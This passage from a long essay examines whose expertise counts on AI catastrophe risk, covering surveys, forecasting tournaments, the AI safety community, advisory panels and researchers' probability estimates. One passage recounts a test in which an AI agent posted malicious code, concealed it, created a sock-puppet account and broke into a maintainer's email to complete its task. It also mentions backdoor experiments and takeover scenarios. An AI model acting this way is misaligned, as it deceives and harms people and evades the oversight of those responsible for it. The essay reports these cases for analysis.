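The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found popular. Some prominent people in the field now expect major changes much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Clark and Christiano are well placed to see what the newest systems can do, but they were not chosen at random, and Clark's company benefits if investors expect rapid progress.

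Some of the survey's predictions about AI can be checked long before its predictions about extinction. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which they expected in the 2040s at the earliest. But judgments about AI's mathematical ability can quickly become outdated. Grace and colleagues mention an April 2024 report that found AI still behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

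People who predict AI's abilities therefore get some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought they lacked. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks and published the anonymised answers, so anyone can score the predictions as the outcomes become known. It would be worth checking whether the most accurate respondents gave higher or lower probabilities of extinction. Each person predicted only four tasks, so individual scores would mostly reflect luck, but a pattern might show up across more than two thousand people. That pattern would show which view of extinction goes with better foresight about AI, though not which view is right.

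### What knowledge of AI leaves out

AI researchers know how training shapes a model, which faults survive testing and roughly what the next systems might be able to do. They can't predict from this knowledge how a government would react to the first serious incident, or whether a company would shut down its most profitable product on a safety team's advice.

Even the dangers that AI researchers rate as most serious often depend on facts outside their field. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent thought there was reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A specialist in language models may know whether a model would give useful instructions, but the number of deaths would also depend on how hard the laboratory work is, how quickly health authorities detect an outbreak and how soon a vaccine is ready. The disempowerment described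 in the survey also had to be permanent, so respondents had to judge whether the survivors of a disaster could rebuild their institutions, which is a question for historians and specialists in disaster recovery.

These other judgments can produce most of the disagreement. Suppose two AI researchers both think there is a 40 percent chance that someone will build a system able and inclined to seize control. One thinks governments and companies would fail to stop such a system 5 percent of the time, and the other thinks 50 percent. If every such failure is permanent, their probabilities of catastrophe are 2 percent and 20 percent, although they agree about AI.

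A survey could separate the two questions by asking AI researchers only how likely such a system is to be built, and asking people who study governments, companies and conflict how likely governments and companies would be to fail if it were. The second group would need a detailed description of the system, since their answers would depend on how quickly it acted and how many copies were already running.

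## Forecasting tournaments: the question given to skilled predictors

The best forecasters have often been good at predicting things like how governments and companies will behave. On the method account, they are the natural people to ask about AI catastrophe, because they have a tested skill at answering questions about the future. Goldman, however, calls forecasting "only one domain out of many". He is surely right that we should not judge every expert by their predictions, since a historian can know a great deal about the fall of Rome without being able to predict anything. But he also assumes that forecasting is a domain, which is less clear.

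### A domain or a skill?

The future is an odd subject matter because the things in it, such as next year's wheat harvest and next year's elections, can have little in common except that they haven't happened yet. A question can also stop being about the future without changing its subject. In 2022, forecasters could disagree about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but now anyone can look up the answer.

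Forecasting looks more like a domain if we define it by its method. A good forecaster estimating whether a government will fall within a year starts with how often such governments fall, adjusts for what is unusual about this one, and changes the estimate in small steps as news arrives. The same routine works for ceasefires and trade deals. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and other psychologists ran a series of tournaments on such questions from 2011 to 2015 and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that most of today's superforecasters come from those tournaments, and that Mellers and her colleagues found superforecasters' accuracy persisted over several years of geopolitical questions. A good record in short-term geopolitical forecasting one year therefore predicts a good record the next, which makes this kind of forecasting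 projectible.

Forecasters still need information to apply the routine. A superforecaster with a question about wheat first has to read about rainfall and fertiliser prices, just as a statistician studying lung cancer has to learn something about the disease. In this respect, forecasting is a skill that people use in many subjects.

Some researchers treat forecasting in a particular subject as its own domain of expertise. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed eight "AI forecasting domain experts" and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). The first label implies that someone can be an expert in predicting AI without being a superforecaster, and presumably that skill at building AI is not enough to qualify.

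### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, compared the two kinds of expertise in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities for disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, and answered many shorter-range questions.

A "domain expert" in the tournament was an expert in the subject of the particular question. Analysts sorted the experts by their publications and work history into 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, plus 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity. The institute had defined the domain as AI rather than AI catastrophe, so a researcher who had only worked on making AI more capable could count as a domain expert on whether AI would cause human extinction, but people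 who studied extinction professionally did not.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams where the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

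Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median probabilities. Here, a catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01 percent | 0.35 percent |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73 percent | 5 percent |
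| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13 percent | 12 percent |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001 percent | 0.02 percent |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |

Neither definition includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

The forecasters also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 7 of 163 participants, six of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. No evidence could change the mind of someone who really gave an event zero chance, though Grilo supposes these participants meant only that the chance was astronomically low. Even without the zeros, the yearly risk at the 95th percentile of answers was almost 500,000 times the risk at the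 5th.

### What they disagreed about

After months of discussion, hardly anyone had changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that people who gave high probabilities for AI disasters tended to do the same for biological disasters and nuclear war. This is hard to explain if the AI estimates came mainly from knowledge of AI, because knowing how to train a language model is not a reason to expect nuclear war. Part of each person's answer probably came from a general view of how fragile the world is.

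Knowledge of AI also seems to explain little of the gap between the two groups. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The comparison is rough, because the later question covered extinction from any cause. But if the groups had mainly disagreed about when AGI would arrive, assuming its arrival should have brought their estimates much closer.

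The teams' recorded arguments suggest other reasons for their disagreement. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that governments would regulate AI or keep it out of critical systems. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, and that people would hand critical systems over to AI because it would be so much more efficient. Neither an AI researcher nor a superforecaster whose record is on elections has an obvious advantage on most of these points.

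Nobody could check the long-range answers during the tournament, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. High scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts.

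Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate over short periods. However, the superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so the method may partly measure how well someone knows that community, much as Collins knew which papers gravitational-wave physicists would ignore.

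### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and four of those questions concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests called MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

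| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would treat them as independent, and would imply that the experts gave this combination of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. It would be safer to treat the results as closer to one surprise, to which the experts gave two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

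Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own domain were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters must therefore have made up for their mistakes about AI on other topics, including climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters forecast that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured from the air, and the experts forecast 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

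One possible explanation for both results is that superforecasters generally expect less change than specialists do, which helped them with hydrogen and hurt them with AI. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. A habit of expecting little change works well when most questions are about things that change slowly, and it can be mistaken for a broad skill at prediction. The same habit could produce badly wrong forecasts about AI catastrophe.

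The AI experts' better forecasts may have the same explanation. If specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, that tendency would have made the climate experts wrong and the AI experts less wrong, and the better forecasts would be little evidence of the AI experts' understanding. Six questions are too few to tell whether this is the case.

The institute also found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and their views of the long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy could still be a guide to long-range accuracy, because nobody yet knows which long-range forecasts are right. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so their accuracy may have varied too little for a relationship to show, as with the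 tax advisers who all scored about 90 percent. But for now, the forecasters' track records in this tournament don't help a listener choose between 0.38 and 3 percent.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts with opposing views of the risk from AI to find out why people disagreed about it so much. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out where they differ. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

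The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) at about 25 percent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end, but the two groups barely moved closer.

The researchers asked participants how they would change their estimates if certain things did or did not happen by 2030, and used the answers to calculate how much each question was likely to narrow the gap. The best question would close about 1 percentage point of roughly 25. One example shows why the figure is so small. The researchers asked whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the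 sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave it only about a 1 percent chance, so the expected rise was 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009 percentage points.

Evidence could still bring the groups together, although they did not expect it to. The sceptics might be wrong about what will happen by 2030. If an evaluator did report such a finding, the sceptics' estimate would become ten times as high.

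The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked about a wider range of outcomes over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would either cause extinction or contribute to the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in human wellbeing. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their estimates had differed by a factor of 250 on the narrower question about this century, which means that much of their disagreement is about how quickly things could go wrong.

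How quickly things could go wrong depends on institutions as well as on AI. Karger thinks the evidence supports two explanations for the gap: different expectations about the long run, and more basic differences in worldview, such as whether regulators usually respond well. Neither a publication record in machine learning nor a good score on geopolitical questions shows that someone's worldview is right.

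### Superforecasters change their minds about AI progress

Superforecasters have become much less sceptical about the speed of AI progress since the 2022 tournament. At that time they gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while domain experts gave 9 percent. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the two groups gave similar dates and the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress.

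The survey counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' median date would be some years later, because they gave a 20 percent chance that AGI would not arrive this century.

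The superforecasters also changed their answers more than the experts did when the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about the impact of AI by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

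People who had underestimated AI revised their views when the results came in, which is a mark of skill. Their revisions also suggest that predicting AI progress is now closer to the questions on which superforecasters built their records, because new results arrive every few weeks and there are trends to extrapolate. Even so, both groups expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of about three and a half hours, and before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

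Forecasters who agree about AGI may still disagree about catastrophe. In the same survey, superforecasters expected AGI sooner than experts did, yet 70 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts. These were not the same experts as in 2022, and a person can expect benefits while fearing a small chance of disaster. But the 2026 dates are no reason to think that superforecasters have adopted the AI experts' view of the danger.

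### From one-year questions to an event without precedent

Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to the distant future or to events unlike those they have predicted accurately before. Forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100 involves all three. The tournament gives some evidence that their skill transfers between subjects, since they matched specialists overall on questions about climate, weapons and AI. But those questions had short deadlines, so they don't show that the skill transfers to distant dates. That is a different kind of transfer, as Barnett and Ceci's list of dimensions would lead us to expect.

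The forecasters' usual routine would need a sensible starting point for their skill to extend that far. Someone who starts from our species' survival over about 300,000 years will begin with a tiny probability of catastrophe, while someone who starts from what happened to other animals when a more capable species arrived will begin with a much larger one. This is the reference class problem again. Forecasters can learn from experience which starting points work for elections, but no one has had that experience with AI that could replace us.

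Forecasters would also need to be accurate about small probabilities, which ordinary tournaments barely test. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, someone who said 12 percent will score 0.0144 and someone who said 2.13 percent will score about 0.0005, a difference of 0.014. On an ordinary question about an event that does happen, the difference between saying 60 and 70 percent is 0.07, or five times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be poor at distinguishing 2 percent from 12.

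The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters and AI experts have more practice with probabilities and would probably be harder to influence, but a much smaller effect could still account for the eightfold difference between 0.38 and 3 percent.

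Finally, forecasters would have to be as careful with long-range questions, where nobody can soon prove them wrong, as with short-range ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback recedes. This explanation could apply equally to a superforecaster who dismisses the risk, since that forecast won't be tested for decades either.

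More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. It could test small probabilities sooner by collecting 300 unrelated events to which AI experts would give about 3 percent and superforecasters about 0.38 percent. About nine of these events would happen if the experts were right, and about one if the superforecasters were. The result would show which group handles small probabilities better, but it would be a good guide to AI catastrophe only if each group's estimates of these events and of AI catastrophe came from the same habits of thought.

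## AI safety researchers: a community formed around the question

Unlike most AI researchers and superforecasters, AI safety researchers spend their working lives on AI catastrophe, or at least on keeping advanced AI under human control. On the community account they are the natural experts, since anyone who wanted to learn what people know about AI catastrophe would work with them.

People raised the question long before a community formed around it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, traces the word "singularity", meaning a point at which technology advances too fast to comprehend, to John von Neumann in the 1950s. The mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The futurist Ray Kurzweil looked forward to such an explosion, while the novelist and computer scientist Vernor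 Vinge warned in 1993 that it could end in the "physical extinction of the human race". These writers shared an idea but had no common training or methods.

### Signs of a community

By 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. *Field Building Analysis*, an online overview, puts yearly growth since 2020 at 21 percent for technical work and 30 percent for the rest. At those rates, about half the people in the field in 2025 had joined within the previous three years, or more than half if some earlier members had left. Collins and Evans judge people partly by how long they have been in a field's conversation, and many AI safety researchers have not been in theirs very long.

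Newcomers often enter the field through training programmes. MATS pairs them with experienced researchers, ARENA teaches them the engineering, and BlueDot runs introductory courses. According to *Field Building Analysis*, 37 percent of people who took BlueDot's 2022 course went on to work full time in AI safety. Researchers argue on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and publish at the same conferences as other AI researchers. Some work in government institutes that test AI models, and others work in company teams. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that at Anthropic Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which studies how to give AI the aims its makers intend, and Samuel Marks leads the Cognitive Oversight team.

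The community also has its own vocabulary. Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", which is basic to AI safety. Another term is "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls this way of talking a "probabilistic dialect". Inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. When the host of a Redwood Research podcast asked his colleague Ryan Greenblatt for his p(doom), Greenblatt first wanted to settle which event they were talking about. Newcomers can easily look up the term, but they need many such conversations to learn what a colleague means by 10 percent.

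The people are closely connected too. In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) introduced the researcher Paul Christiano as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a board member of another research organisation and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. Christiano had also led a team at OpenAI and helped found a summer programme for high-school students. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Such careers spread tacit knowledge quickly, but they also make agreement between organisations weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people may have shaped the views of all of them.

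### Whom the official panels look for

Three international bodies have had to decide what kind of expert they need to assess AI, and none asked for experts on AI catastrophe as such.

The European Union was the most specific. It has a panel of 60 scientists who advise the regulators enforcing its AI Act and can alert them to dangerous models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of influential research, and expertise in at least one of eight areas:

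- evaluating what models can do and what effects they have;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical safeguards and company procedures;
- misuse and other risks from the way people use models;
- cyberattacks;
- the AI companies' own security;
- risks that emerge from a model's tendencies and abilities;
- measuring the computing power used in training.

The call mentions loss of control under two of these areas, misuse and emergent risks. A specialist in measuring computing power could therefore join without having thought about catastrophe, while someone who had focused almost entirely on catastrophe would have had to apply as an expert in risk assessment or one of the other areas.

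This makes sense for a panel with many tasks, since different members can take different ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the European Commission appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. But a formal alert about a dangerous model needs the support of a majority of the members, or at least 31 people. If the alert concerned loss of control, many members would be voting outside their speciality and would have to decide which colleagues to trust.

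The regulation also excludes anyone who works for a company that provides AI models. This protects the panel from conflicts of interest, but it excludes Hubinger and many others who study the most capable systems every day. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three members.

Ten members of the resulting panel belong to ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers. Others come from the AI safety community, including Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, whose appointment CAIS (2026) announced. The European Commission recruited specialists in parts of the problem, but the panel's members chose a chair who had long worked on the whole of it, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.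 The Commission says that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* gave three criteria: outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. "Safety & alignment" appears in a long list of relevant subjects, alongside robotics, agriculture and international law. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 places, according to the panel's FAQ. The members elected two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, which excludes one possible route to catastrophe, a war in which armies have handed decisions to machines.

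The third body wrote the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers. The report covers many dangers of general-purpose AI, from cyberattacks to loss of control. It describes how experts disagree about loss of control but does not settle on a probability.

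Bengio also chaired that report, and he is a member of the EU panel. If all three bodies warned about loss of control, their warnings would not be three independent opinions.

### Hubinger's 10 percent

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed that it could, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to develop one. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that he thought the risk from current models was low.

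Few companies would advertise by announcing that they don't know how to control their product, but some people dismissed the post as marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

Hubinger's daily work bears on part of what he said. In 2024, for example, he led an experiment in which researchers gave language models a hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not remove it. He knows which methods his team has tried and how they failed, so a listener has good reason to believe him when he says that nobody at Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence.

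The 10 percent estimate requires much more. Hubinger has to judge whether anyone will build superintelligence within ten years, whether companies will release it without knowing how to control it, and whether governments will let them. He also has to judge whether an uncontrolled system would kill everyone, which he cannot learn from experiments on language models. Killing everyone is much harder than seizing power or killing most people. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction.

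In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Gold, a software engineer, objects that when Hubinger, Anthropic's "alignment science lead", puts a number on existential risk from AI, the public takes it for an expert estimate. He argues that epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks during the pandemic, but no field has a record of predicting extinction from AI. He adds that Hubinger finished college only in 2019 and that alignment researchers seldom know much about biology, infrastructure or government. He thinks they should warn people without giving probabilities.

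Gold is right about the missing record and that a job title can suggest more expertise than a person has. His remedy is less convincing. "Serious risk" could mean 1 percent to one listener and 50 percent to another, and a researcher who uses only words is no more reliable than one who uses numbers. Researchers would do better to give the number and say how much of it comes from research.

### Christiano's coin flip

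Christiano came closer to doing this. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in his sense could leave everyone alive, so it is a broader outcome than the extinction Hubinger had in mind.

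Christiano had already given figures in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). A week after the first lecture, he gave more in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

| Date in 2026 | Period | Assumption | Chance of takeover or irreversible loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | One year | None | 4 percent |
| 9 September | Three years | None | 15 percent |
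| 9 November | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10 percent |

The coin flip was conditional on nobody slowing down, so it does not mean that his three-year estimate had jumped from 15 to 50 percent. His one-year estimate may not have moved much either. The news headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned his words into a definite figure, but someone who still believed the risk was 4 percent could also say that it was more like 10 percent than 1.

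Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, dividing a takeover risk of more than 10 percent by one-third gives a chance of more than 30 percent that superintelligence, once built, would take over within the year.

He has good evidence for some of this. He knows from his work on human feedback that training rewards a system for getting high scores, not for wanting what its makers want. In Toronto he described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public website to complete a task. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second account that posed as an ordinary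 user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

Other researchers can examine this case and try to repeat it. It shows that an AI agent may deceive and manipulate people to finish a task, which is an important step in the argument that AI could take over. It does not show how often agents behave like this, or whether a stronger system would succeed against governments that were trying to stop it. Constantin reports that Christiano also pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results are a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but they are little help in predicting what it would do.

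Christiano wrote in September that the final figures express his subjective beliefs, show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and are not based on a model. He does not claim that his research yields them. Three years earlier, he warned an audience of alignment researchers that his talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), would be "completely non-technical".

### A community of the worried?

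Other critics are more concerned with how the community formed than with what any one member says. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, examine existential risk studies, a field that covers every threat to humanity's survival and overlaps with AI safety in its people, ideas and funders. They argue that one outlook, which they call techno-utopian, has dominated it. It combines three beliefs:

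- technology should carry us beyond our present human nature;
- the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing;
- our most important duty is to people who may live in the far future.

Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold all three views. Yet Nick Bostrom's definitions of existential risk, which are the best known, depend on them. Under these definitions, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived well for a billion years without much new technology, just as it would if it died in a nuclear war. Two of Bostrom's papers had more than 1,000 citations between them, while scholars cited rival frameworks far less. The main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors paid for much of the work.

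Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual outlook can still be correct. Their criticism also has little force against Hubinger's estimate, because people can understand what it means for all humans to die without caring about the far future. Their charge of technological determinism is more relevant. People who assume that someone will build superintelligence whatever governments do will give higher probabilities of catastrophe than people who think governments could stop its development. Christiano, at least, does not assume this, since his estimate depends on whether development slows.

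A simpler worry is that people join the community because they are already afraid of AI. Suppose 1,000 equally able people read the same arguments. Afterwards 600 of them put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent, 300 at 10 percent and 100 at 50 percent, so the median estimate is 1 percent. If 1 percent of the least worried group, 10 percent of the middle group and 40 percent of the most worried group go to work in AI safety, the field gains 6, 30 and 40 people from the three groups. The median estimate among these recruits is 50 percent, although they know no more than the people who stayed away.

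Defenders reply that every field attracts people who think its subject important, and that nobody discounts what oncologists say about cancer because they chose to study it. The comparison is imperfect, because a student can think earthquakes important without having any opinion on whether one will strike next year, whereas a career studying AI catastrophe appeals mainly to people who think it has a real chance of happening. But even someone who puts that chance at 1 percent could reasonably decide that so great a disaster deserves a lifetime's work.

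Selection also works in the other direction. People who think the danger is small are freer to take jobs making AI more capable, so a survey of AI researchers in general may over-represent them.

Defenders can also point to how much the community disagrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Chivers notes that Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, debated the forecaster Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50 percent, and Erdil put it at about 20 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They also disagreed about how well such systems would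 treat people.

These disputes show that members don't have to accept an official answer, but selection may still have shifted the typical answer. The 76 recruits in the example were selected and still disagree, with estimates from 1 to 50 percent.

People who became worried only after a career spent on something else are better evidence against the objection. Hinton told the audience in Toronto that he and his colleagues had long assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He changed his mind after decades of building the technology, so he had not chosen his field out of fear. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for that work, has long dismissed the danger.

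## Does the AI catastrophe question itself mark out a domain?

Hinton and LeCun know much the same things about neural networks, so their disagreement about the danger probably comes from other parts of the question. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate those parts. They begin with an argument that has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
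2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect one of these premises to fail. Cappelen and his colleagues describe four main ways that could happen, which they call survival stories. AI never becomes extremely powerful if scientists hit a barrier they cannot overcome (technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (cultural plateau). Extremely powerful AI does not destroy humanity if its goals keep it from doing so (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable any system that would (oversight).

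Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include AI that holds political power but leaves people much freedom in their private lives, though a broader definition of catastrophe could include this. The period is also unusually long, at a few thousand years.

Each story faces its own difficulty and needs evidence from different fields.

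| Survival story | Main difficulty | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI has improved quickly, and companies are spending heavily to improve it further | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics |
| Cultural plateau | The whole world would have to stop, though each country and company gains by carrying on | Political science, international law, history |
| Alignment | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI | Machine learning, game theory, philosophy |
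| Oversight | Every safeguard can fail, and more powerful systems need better safeguards | Computer security, reliability engineering, psychology |

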